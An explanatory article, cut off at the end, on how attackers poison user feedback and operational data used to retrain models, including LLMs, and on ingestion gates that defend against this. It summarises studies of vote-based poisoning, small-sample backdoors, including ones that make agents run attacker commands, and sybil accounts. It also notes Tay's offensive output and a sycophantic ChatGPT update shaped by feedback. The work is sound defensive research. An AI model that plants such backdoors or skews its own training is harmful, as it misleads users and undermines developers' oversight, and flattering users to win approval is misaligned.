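# Quarantine and ingestion gates for operational data before retraining

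## How field data reaches retraining and where gates stand

Operational data is what a deployed AI system collects in use, such as ratings, corrections, reports, logs and sensor recordings. Developers feed much of it back into training because conditions change after release and users run into faults that no test set covers. A retraining cycle is one round of collecting data, training an updated model and releasing it. A batch is the operational data that goes forward together for one cycle.

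Developers do not know most of the people who supply this data, and a few of those people want the next model to behave in ways the developer does not want. Developers therefore put ingestion gates between collection and training. These are checks that determine whether, when and with what weight operational data enters training. Data that has not yet cleared the gates is in quarantine, meaning the developer stores it but does not train on it.

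### One rating, from tap to release

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can leave by holding a finger on an answer. A user who leaves a heart at the end of a friendly chat has written her prompts and the heart into Meta's logs. She has also partly written the answer, since her prompts steered the model towards it. This access is useful to an attacker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user can change a model for everybody through prompts and votes.

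Once the record is in storage, only the operator's own engineers and intruders who gain their access can alter it. The usual protections come from ordinary computer security. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends letting only authorised people modify training data and keeping an audit trail of who handled what.

The data team then selects the training examples. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Meta's team built a set of 1 million examples, marked each answer 1 or 0 according to whether it had received one, and raised the proportion of hearts to 10%. This hundredfold increase helps the developer learn from a rare signal, but it would help an attacker just as much. Each example includes up to ten turns of conversation, so the user's text enters the dataset along with her rating. The team tried a light filter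 against ratings that penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, saw only marginal gains, and went ahead without major filtering. It knowingly kept adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety objective during training.

The heart trains the chatbot indirectly, through a reward model, a smaller model that estimates the probability that an answer will earn a heart. The chatbot then produces answers, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards those that score well. Meta combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, both built on the judgements of expert annotators, so the annotators can also write to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply such data.

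Before release, Meta ran a live comparison of three versions, each on at least 1 million prompts. The version that weighted hearts most heavily drew 28% more of them than the baseline. Users' reactions during such a trial help decide which version ships, which gives users a second chance to influence the model. This also happens at OpenAI. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update goes through offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and safety tests, and then a trial with a small number of users whose thumbs up and down count as evidence.

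Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model's score as a release check, alongside others. The score predicted how often live users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But the reward model was trained on users' hearts, so an attacker who manipulated it would corrupt both the training signal and the release check. This is the reason to keep a trusted holdout, a test set from a controlled source that is never used for training and is closed to contributors.

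### Poisoning, and data that is merely bad

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A poisoned example is therefore a training example that someone supplies to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants.

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is meant to raise the model's errors in general. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal such attacks because overall accuracy drops. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods a mailbox with spam containing a competitor's name until the filter starts to discard the competitor's genuine offers. Many targeted attacks use a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a phrase or a sound that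 activates the unwanted behaviour. (NIST puts backdoors in a separate class, but here they count as targeted.) A model with a backdoor can score well on an ordinary test because the test does not contain the trigger.

When a model is retrained on operational data, attackers can also exploit timing. NIST describes intrusion detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent readings because the normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the data is being gathered, so that the retrained detector misses the real attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied models that update as examples stream in. They distinguished attackers who target only the final model from those who target every model along the way, and found that attackers who exploited the order of the stream did significantly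 more harm than those who ignored it.

This also happens outside laboratories. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, was the early public warning. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline after it posted offensive tweets. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability within 24 hours of launch, but did not attribute the tweets to retraining. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The popular account that Tay learned its offensive views from users therefore goes further than Microsoft's own explanation.

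Much harmful feedback doesn't come from attackers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of chat logs and found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused. At OpenAI, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that tended to favour agreeable answers probably contributed to an excessively flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. Some Meta models trained on users' heart reactions began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!".

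Poisoning differs from biased or careless data in intent, which logs do not record. The distinction still matters for choosing gates. A limit on individual contributors does little to reduce unintentional bias, because that bias comes in small amounts from thousands of ordinary accounts. A test of the trained model can detect the damage whether or not it was intended.

### The six gates

In pipeline order, the gates are these:

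1. Source trust weighting looks at the contributor. Each one gets a source trust weight, a number based on past record that sets how much their data counts.
2. A contribution cap looks at volume. It limits how much one contributor can add to, or change in, one retraining cycle.
3. An anomaly filter looks at the example itself and removes it if it looks unlike the rest of the data.
4. Delayed inclusion relies on the passage of time. The developer holds data for a set period before it may enter training, in the hope that abuse comes to light meanwhile.
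5. Holdout replay looks at the trained model. The developer trains a trial model with the new data, the one exception to quarantine, and runs it on the trusted holdout before release.
6. Human review adds a person's judgement, either on single examples that the automatic gates could not settle or on the trial model as a whole.

Several of these practices are old. Bursztein already recommended limiting each user's examples or giving them decaying weights, comparing the new classifier with the previous one, and requiring the new one to classify a "golden" dataset correctly before launch.

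### What counts as success

The most direct measure of a gate is the share of attempted poisoned records that pass its admission check and can reach the learner. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) calls this the effective poisoning rate. The rate can be misleading, since one attack in the paper scored 100% because the attacker discarded chemically invalid candidates during the search and submitted only valid ones. Attackers who can run a gate's rules themselves may never submit the records it would have stopped.

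The second measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the retrained model does what the attacker wanted. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger meant to switch a model from English to German, then counted how often the model switched when the trigger appeared.

The third is how much effort the attack takes, measured in accounts, submissions and weeks. A gate that forces an attacker to buy a thousand accounts is useful even if a determined attacker still gets through.

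Gates also have downsides for defenders. They can remove honest data, which is called a false rejection. Waiting also makes the training data less fresh, so the model is slower to pick up new words, new products or new kinds of spam.

A filter can admit a much smaller share of the poisoned data without lowering the attack success rate. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of assorted words and relabelled them all as "left", so that a model trained on them would output "left" whenever someone clapped. They then compared filters. The fourth column gives the number of poisoned recordings left over, calculated from their percentages.

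| Filter | Poisoned data removed | Honest data removed | Poisoned recordings left | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5,407 | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | 30.04% | about 3,800 | 99.51% | 86.03% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | about 1,600 | 99.51% | 70.84% |
| Clustering | 99.57% | 7.42% | about 23 | 1.72% | 93.64% |
| Clustering in two passes | 99.72% | 5.50% | about 15 | 0.25% | 91.37% |

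The spectral filter, which scores examples by how much they stand out in a model's internal representation, removed 70% of the poisoned examples. But the attack still worked as well as it did after random deletion, and the filter discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. The two-pass clustering filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0.25%, the same rate Thebaud and colleagues measured with a perfect filter.

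This is because a model needs only a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the planted behavior, so a filter that removes only the surplus changes nothing. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while 100 documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, the later stage of training that operational data usually feeds, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. So an operator cannot count on a large batch to dilute the poison, and a 70% block rate means little without the number of poisoned examples that remain. The figure of 250 applies to one kind of backdoor, however, and cannot be used to predict how many bad ratings would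 compromise a given chatbot.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival. In their largest model, the poison shifted preferences by 19 percentage points. Further tuning on clean data masked most of that effect, leaving a shift of only 2.6 points, even though the same poison had got into the training data.

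### Counting what gets through

Since the number of survivors matters so much, it helps to have a simple way of estimating it:

admitted poisoned examples = accounts × examples per account after the cap × share that passes the other gates

If 40 accounts are each capped at 5 examples and the other gates pass a quarter of those, at most 40 × 5 × 0.25 = 50 examples get through.

A cap fixes the middle term but doesn't limit the number of accounts. An attacker can respond with sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one party posing as separate contributors. Bursztein observed that such limits, now common across the industry, are a major reason black markets in accounts flourish, so in practice part of the defence depends on the price of an account.

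When several gates stand in a row, the operator can multiply their pass rates to get the last term only if each rate is measured on the examples that reach that gate. Two filters that each stop half of the poisoned examples may stop the same easily detected half, in which case the second adds nothing. The count also treats every admitted example as equal, so it overstates the danger when trust weighting reduces the influence of some examples instead of excluding them.

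Graf and colleagues calculated how many attempts an attacker would need to poison a language model by posting comments on public web pages and hoping that a crawler collects them for training. Web comments are not operational data, but the same arithmetic applies. Site owners decide whether to allow comments, and 3.4% of pages had them. Text extraction, which the crawler's operator or the model developer controls, kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted, and the developer's filters passed 5.5% of those. Together, these rates give each attempt about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker who needs n poisoned documents and succeeds with probability p must try n/p times, so 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues still judge the attack practical, because software can post the comments.

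## Poisoning a language model through upvotes

People who vote on a chatbot's answers have less control over training data than most contributors, because they write the prompt and give a thumbs up or down, but the model writes the answer. Developers had reasons to think such votes were fairly safe. Thousands of honest users should outweigh one malicious voter, training on preferences seemed to change little beyond tone and style, and no user can dictate the text that enters training. *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues at MIT (first posted in July 2025 and since revised), tested these assumptions. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already described poisoning through the prompts that users supply. In the MIT attack, the user also votes, to reinforce false statements that the model itself has produced.

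### How a vote changes a model

Preference tuning trains a model on people's judgements of answers. Meta's team did this in two steps, first training a reward model on the judgements and then using it to tune the chatbot. Two common methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers, each marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes KTO as basically DPO without the pairs, which makes it a more natural fit for votes in a chat window.

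Both methods keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training and track one quantity for each answer:

r = log(probability of the answer in the new model ÷ probability of the answer in the frozen copy)

Let r be the natural log of an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. It begins at zero and rises to about 0.69 if training makes the answer twice as likely. Neither KTO nor DPO checks whether an answer is true. KTO raises r for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. DPO widens the gap between the preferred answer's r and the rejected answer's r, and it can do this partly by making the rejected answer less likely.

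An attacker can only upvote answers that the model actually gives, so she needs prompts that sometimes produce the answer she wants. She can then upvote that answer when it appears and downvote the alternative. If the model already gives the wanted answer every time, an upvote changes little because the probability has almost no room to rise. Her prompts must also resemble the questions other people will ask, or the change may not carry over to those questions.

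It was easy to make a model vary its answers in this way. On a conference poster, Hillel and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave the wanted answer 43% of the time, and the two smaller models in the study did so 47% and 68% of the time. The team tested GPT-5 only on this first step and did not retrain it.

### What the votes changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. Both are small next to commercial chatbots. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of rated answers and stood in for honest users. The researchers assembled the logs that a malicious user would have left, without collecting votes from live users. They then tuned the model with KTO, which took less than an hour on one processor.

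One target was an invented animal called a "wag". The researchers asked the retrained model to choose between a false statement about it and the kind of answer the original model would have given. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, and the highest rate came from prompts that also contained the target question. Guessing between two options would give about 51%, so at the low end the attack removed the model's preference for the right answer without creating a firm preference for the wrong one.

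After poisoning, the model picked invented financial headlines, such as one about an emergency interest rate rise, about 81% of the time, a higher rate than for the invented animal. But it had already picked them 34% of the time before poisoning, so the gain of 47 percentage points is no larger than the gain for the animal.

The attack still succeeded 73% of the time with a larger amount of clean data, when about 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in these experiments, so a release check that measures only general ability would have passed the poisoned models.

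Multiple-choice questions show the model the false answer, but most users ask open questions, and on those the results were uneven. When the model was asked for code, 60% of its answers contained the planted flaw, which disables the check of a website's identity. Invented facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers. They reached 16% of those answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, a share that no ordinary user could supply to a popular service. The poster gives similarly low figures, 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, even with a large volume of training data.

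The difference may arise because insecure code requires only a small change to an answer the model would write anyway, while an invented fact has to be made up from scratch. The two kinds of test also differed in training. For open-ended answers, the team used a lower learning rate and three passes over the data, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse.

The scoring may miss some weaker effects. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers, with a weight of 0.7 on outright repetition of the planted claim and 0.3 on subtler signs such as a negative slant. An answer counted as poisoned if its combined score was at least 0.4, so a negative slant alone was not enough.

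The team also measured what an attacker could do by writing the training examples directly. With the same 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Restricting the attacker to votes on the model's own text therefore removed most of her influence over open-ended answers. Many products also collect corrections, in which the user writes the answer, so on this evidence an operator should admit corrections more cautiously than votes.

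DPO produced much smaller effects, with success rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers. The paper's abstract says the effects persist under both methods, which is a generous reading of those numbers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result when 10% of the preference pairs taught a negative stance towards AI. The models learned the preference but expressed it only partly in their own answers. The paper suggests that DPO rewards the relative standing of two answers and does not directly make the poisoned answer likely.

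Treating DPO as a defence would be a mistake, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high attack success rates under DPO on models that handle both images and text, with only 2% of the data poisoned. The attacker in that study could create the preference pairs and keep the ones that scored as most damaging, which someone who only votes cannot do.

Hillel and colleagues tested the attack with two invented animals, four headlines and one kind of insecure code. They didn't test it on a commercial training pipeline, and they acknowledge that providers may already filter out such feedback. The experiments show that votes can plant a falsehood in a small model when the feedback isn't filtered, but not how likely the attack is to succeed against a real product.

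### Why honest votes do not drown out the poison

Honest votes can directly counteract dishonest ones only where honest users ask the same question and reward a different answer. If 100 dishonest votes are about wags and 10,000 honest votes are about other things, such as recipes and cover letters, the poisoned examples are the model's only evidence about wags. The honest votes give it no reason to answer questions about wags differently.

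The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data is still the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues. Their main experiments tested pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They trained 72 models from scratch on between 6 and 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

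Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage, after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the team planted a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made the model comply with harmful requests. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

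Souly and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Training proceeds in small updates, each based on a handful of examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into each update, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total, which suggests that a model must receive a certain number of separate updates containing poison. If so, clean data can help the attacker by spreading the poison across more updates. Hillel and colleagues updated their model after every 33 examples. In random order, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 would appear in about 59 updates, while 100 among 10,000 clean ones would appear in about 86. This calculation is rough, since each of those 86 updates also contains proportionally less poison, but it makes the 73% less surprising.

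When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining poisoned models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until the researchers added clean ones. In one experiment, each poisoned example showed a user called Michael asking for the name of a bird and getting an American bird name that has fallen out of use. After retraining on 600 such examples, the model answered Michael's unrelated questions in the manner of the 19th century about 8% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same thing and got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

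The explanation is about contrast. In the poisoned examples, the bird question and the name Michael always appear together, so training can tie the odd behaviour to either. The clean examples contain the bird question without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for the strength of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1:

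L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants express how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). The team uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration.

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned examples, L stays near 0.03 however much clean data there is. The corresponding experiment used lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. A second model trained on 5,000 of those lists never answered Michael in German, but after the team mixed 100,000 ordinary lists into the training data,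 it did so 72% of the time. With the number of ordinary lists held at 100,000, the effect appeared once there were about 500 poisoned ones.

This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues varied clean data made up of harmless instructions, unlike the harmful requests in the poison, and it made little difference. Clarke and colleagues varied data that closely resembled the poison, and found that this data made the poison work. Operational data contains both kinds, because when an attacker imitates ordinary requests, many honest requests in the same batch will closely resemble the poison. The MIT team likewise reports in its poster that benign preference data helped the poisoned behaviour to generalise. However, Clarke and colleagues used small language models and trained them on example answers, not votes.

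However, Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. So the poisoned share of the data may matter for some attacks on preference tuning, and the one result with 100 votes among 10,000 doesn't settle whether it does.

The poisoned share of the data matters for indiscriminate attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the pretraining text and found that the increase in the model's loss on clean text grew roughly as a power of that fraction. Diluting this kind of poison with honest data reduces the damage, because the attacker is trying to degrade the model's predictions in general and honest data also affects them in general.

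### A limit on numbers as well as percentages

A gate that uses only a percentage limit becomes looser as a product grows. If an operator caps any group of similar examples at 1% of a batch, a batch of 10,000 can include up to 100 of them, about the number behind the 73% result. A batch of 1 million, the size of Meta's training set of heart reactions, can include up to 10,000. A percentage limit is still useful against indiscriminate attacks, but a targeted attack requires an absolute limit on how many examples may promote the same answer to the same question.

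That limit has to apply across accounts, because 100 sybil accounts can cast one vote each. Grouping examples by content gets around this. The grouping is easier because the poisoned prompts have to stay close to the target question, so they tend to resemble each other. Matching exact text would be too crude, because Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several phrasings worked at least as well as repeating one, and about 2.5% better in open-ended tests.

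The count also has to include examples from earlier retraining cycles. An attacker who submits 20 examples in each of five cycles stays below a limit of 50 per cycle, but a developer who trains on the accumulated data will use all 100.

Thousands of honest users may also upvote much the same answer after a real news event, so a cap strict enough to stop 100 votes from teaching the model a falsehood may also block 100 votes for a correction. Quarantining an oversized group of similar votes for review therefore makes more sense than deleting it.

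There is also no safe number of poisoned examples that an operator can adopt as a limit. A hundred were enough in one vote experiment but too few to make a pretrained model write gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack, planting a trigger that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. At that higher dose, a more natural trigger reached 93% in the largest model, and the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. Anthropic, which took part in the study of 250 documents, cautions that the study's finding may not extend to larger models or more complex behaviour.

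An operator can instead measure the threshold in its own pipeline by planting increasing numbers of harmless test examples and retraining a trial model each time. Given the findings of Clarke and colleagues, the trial model has to train on the full mixture of data planned for release, because a suspicious group of examples can look harmless when tested alone.

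## Weighting contributors by trust: Meta's BlenderBot 3

A limit on similar examples applies regardless of who sent them, so it treats a user with hundreds of accurate corrections the same as an account opened yesterday to vote on one question. Source trust weighting uses contributors' records to distinguish between them.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public in the United States. The study is four years old and its models are tiny by current standards, but it is still useful because it measured the same filters against six kinds of bad contributor.

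### Helpers and trolls

The researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a classifier learns to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled for an earlier project and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half of the users were helpers, who label everything correctly, and half were trolls. The researchers limited the training set to 200 messages, from about 20 users, because a larger set would have made the task too easy. They used another 24 messages for validation, to decide when to stop training and which settings to use.

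Each experiment used one kind of troll:

- Ordinary trolls send everyday messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls also flip 80%, but send hard messages, such as abuse without any swear words.
- Lazy trolls often label at random.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only hard, unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

The researchers tested each classifier on 1,000 clean messages, 900 of them safe. They gave the two classes equal weight, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%. The error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% with ordinary trolls and no filter.

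### From one label to a user's record

Most of the filters start with cross-validation. The operator splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every message a prediction from a model that did not train on it. If the prediction differs from the user's label, the label may be wrong, but the model may also be wrong because some of its training labels came from trolls.

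Removal by example deletes every message where the model disagrees with the user. Removal by user measures how often the model disagrees with each user and deletes everything from users above a threshold. The combined method first deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes the disputed messages from those who remain. In each case the researchers trained a new classifier on what was left.

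A user's record helps because it combines several weak signs. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, whoever sent the message. It will then disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's, so a single disagreement proves little. But a rule that removes users with at least five disagreements in ten messages would catch about 94% of the trolls and 3% of the helpers. This calculation treats the model's mistakes as independent, which overstates the filter's accuracy when trolls have influenced the model.

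Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that scores each message x:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(other messages by the same user)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The operator removes messages that score below a cut-off. The researchers tuned the cut-off and α, which sets how much f(x) counts relative to g.

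Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model gives that label a 60% probability, so f is 0.6. Her other nine messages have an average f of 0.3. With α at 0.5, the message scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A cut-off of 0.5 removes it, although it would have passed on its own f. The same message from a user whose other messages average 0.8 scores 0.70 and stays. Even a message with an f of 0.3 from that second user would stay, with a score of 0.55.

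When α is 1, the record has no effect and the method evaluates each message alone. (The paper's text gives this case as α = 0, which doesn't match its formula.) All of these filters, including the soft method, either keep or remove a message, without giving it partial weight in training.

### What the filters achieved

The table gives the classifier's error rate after each filter. The last column is for a perfect filter that knows which data is bad.

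| Trolls | No filter | By example | By user | By user and example | Soft score | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

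Against ordinary trolls, removal by example reduced the error to 19% and the combined method reduced it to 12%. The combined method was also best or tied for best against four other types of troll. Removing whole users was mostly worse than removing single messages. Ju and colleagues think removing users is too blunt, since a troll who flips 80% of the labels also supplies some correct ones.

The filters removed a lot of honest data. Against ordinary trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the bad messages (its recall), but only 54% of the messages it removed were bad (its precision). If "bad" means falsely labelled, which fits the figures best, about 80 of the 200 training messages were bad. The filter would then have removed about 123 messages, 57 of them correctly labelled. At most 20 of those 57 could have come from trolls, so the helpers would have lost at least 37 of their 100 messages.

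Removal by example had a recall of 68% and a precision of 57%. It removed fewer correct labels, about 41, but left about 26 false ones, against 14 for the combined method. The soft score removed the most false labels, with 95% recall and 52% precision. It left about 4 false labels but only 50 correct ones, which may be why its error was 15% and not lower. An operator with millions of ratings could tolerate such losses more easily than one with a few hundred corrections. But the correct labels lost are not a random sample. They are labels that differ from the model's predictions, and some of those are the most useful for training.

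### When the trolls agree with each other

Every filter except soft bootstrapping raised the error against gaslight trolls. Soft bootstrapping, which blends each user's label with the model's own prediction during training, left the error unchanged at 21%.

Cross-validation can expose a false label only if the rest of the data points to the right one. In this setting every hard, unsafe message is labelled "safe", because the helpers send only everyday messages. A model used to check one troll has learned from the other trolls that such messages are safe, so it accepts his false labels. Removal by example caught 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed was correctly labelled. If those removals included helpers' "unsafe" labels, the filter was discarding examples that the classifier needed. Ju and colleagues also point to the lopsided labels and the lack of correctly labelled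 hard messages.

Removal by user filtered out 63% of the trolls' messages and no honest ones, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that the validation set, which was tiny and also contained trolls' labels, favoured bad settings. An operator who looked only at precision and recall would have approved this filter, even though it nearly doubled the error.

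The votes about invented animals in the MIT experiments create the same difficulty, because they contradict no other user's votes and so nothing counts against the attacker. A natural remedy, which Ju and colleagues did not test, is to give the checking model some correctly labelled hard cases from a trusted source. Those cases would have to be separate from the trusted holdout.

### The real conversations

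Crowdworkers rated 31% of the human messages in a set of BlenderBot 3 conversations as poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers used the majority view.

These users had provided no labels to check, so the researchers scored each message with an existing safety classifier and combined that score with the average for the user's other messages. For several values of α, this found bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The paper shows the result in a graph but gives no figures for the size of the gain.

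This supports using a contributor's record on real data, but only for detection, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations. The crowdworkers also counted nonsense and changes of subject as bad messages, so some of the "trolls" may just have been bored. Nobody in the data was known to be trying to get past a filter.

The study also left open whether a filter's mistakes would grow over repeated retraining. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined this without attackers, using small language models that trained each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In one experiment, on a simulated shopping site, the judge counted polite thanks after a failure as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict,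 kept four of five runs close to the ideal for two weeks. Those runs later declined because too few examples were accepted, although the accepted ones were still clean. Filters that discard nearly half of the correct labels could therefore cause lasting harm themselves.

### Earning trust by reporting spam

Spam filtering used contributors' track records in production long before BlenderBot 3. Vipul Ved Prakash, a founder of the anti-spam company Cloudmark, described its system in *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005). More than a million people reported spam to the network, which began with a few trusted reporters, including Prakash, some early users and Cloudmark staff. When trusted reporters agreed about a message, the system gave a trust point to a few others who had reported it the same way and took points from some who disagreed. Newcomers with enough points became trusted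 and helped select the next trusted reporters.

Only trusted users' reports decided whether the network treated a message as spam. Cloudmark also trained its commercial filters on the reports that passed, so the trust system was an ingestion gate. Prakash argued that the system became harder to cheat as it grew, because a spammer would have to win over more trusted users. He added that a spammer could gain trust only by reporting spam correctly. He gave no figures for how many attacks the system stopped.

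Cloudmark published few details, so Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, designed a similar system in the open and tested it on reports from a large email provider. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes as follows:

after a rewarded report: new trust = trust + a × (1 − trust)

after a wrong report: new trust = trust − b × trust

A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses it with every wrong report. If a is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, a newcomer needs 22 rewarded days in a row to become trusted. If b is 0.9, one wrong report then cuts her trust from 0.90 to 0.09, and she needs another 21 rewarded days to recover.

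The real reports came from a period without known attacks, so the researchers simulated attackers. These attackers held 15% of 1,000 accounts and reported correctly 30% of the time. The strict settings above kept every attacker out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of the honest users. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.1, every honest user got in, but attackers made up 14% of the trusted group.

### Good behaviour first, abuse later

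Simulated attackers who always reported correctly did better. They entered the trusted group even under the strict settings, although they stayed below 20% of it. Zheleva and colleagues point out that these attackers gain nothing until they start to lie, and that the system then downgrades them if enough trusted users contradict them. The downgrade may come soon enough for a spam filter that updates continuously, but an operator who retrains once a month could release a model trained on the false reports before it happens.

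A penalty also has little effect if the attacker can simply open a new account. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences*, a textbook chapter, calls this whitewashing and attributes it to pseudonyms being easy to create. The usual defence is to give new accounts very little trust, so an attacker who starts over has to earn it again.

It is possible to put a firm limit on the damage. In 2007 Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced the "influence limiter" for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. Each new rating moves the prediction. Once the person has rated the item herself, the system can check whether an earlier rating had moved the prediction closer to her view or further away. As Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain, the limiter scales down each rater's influence on the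 next item so that:

largest possible harm ≤ help given so far + c/n

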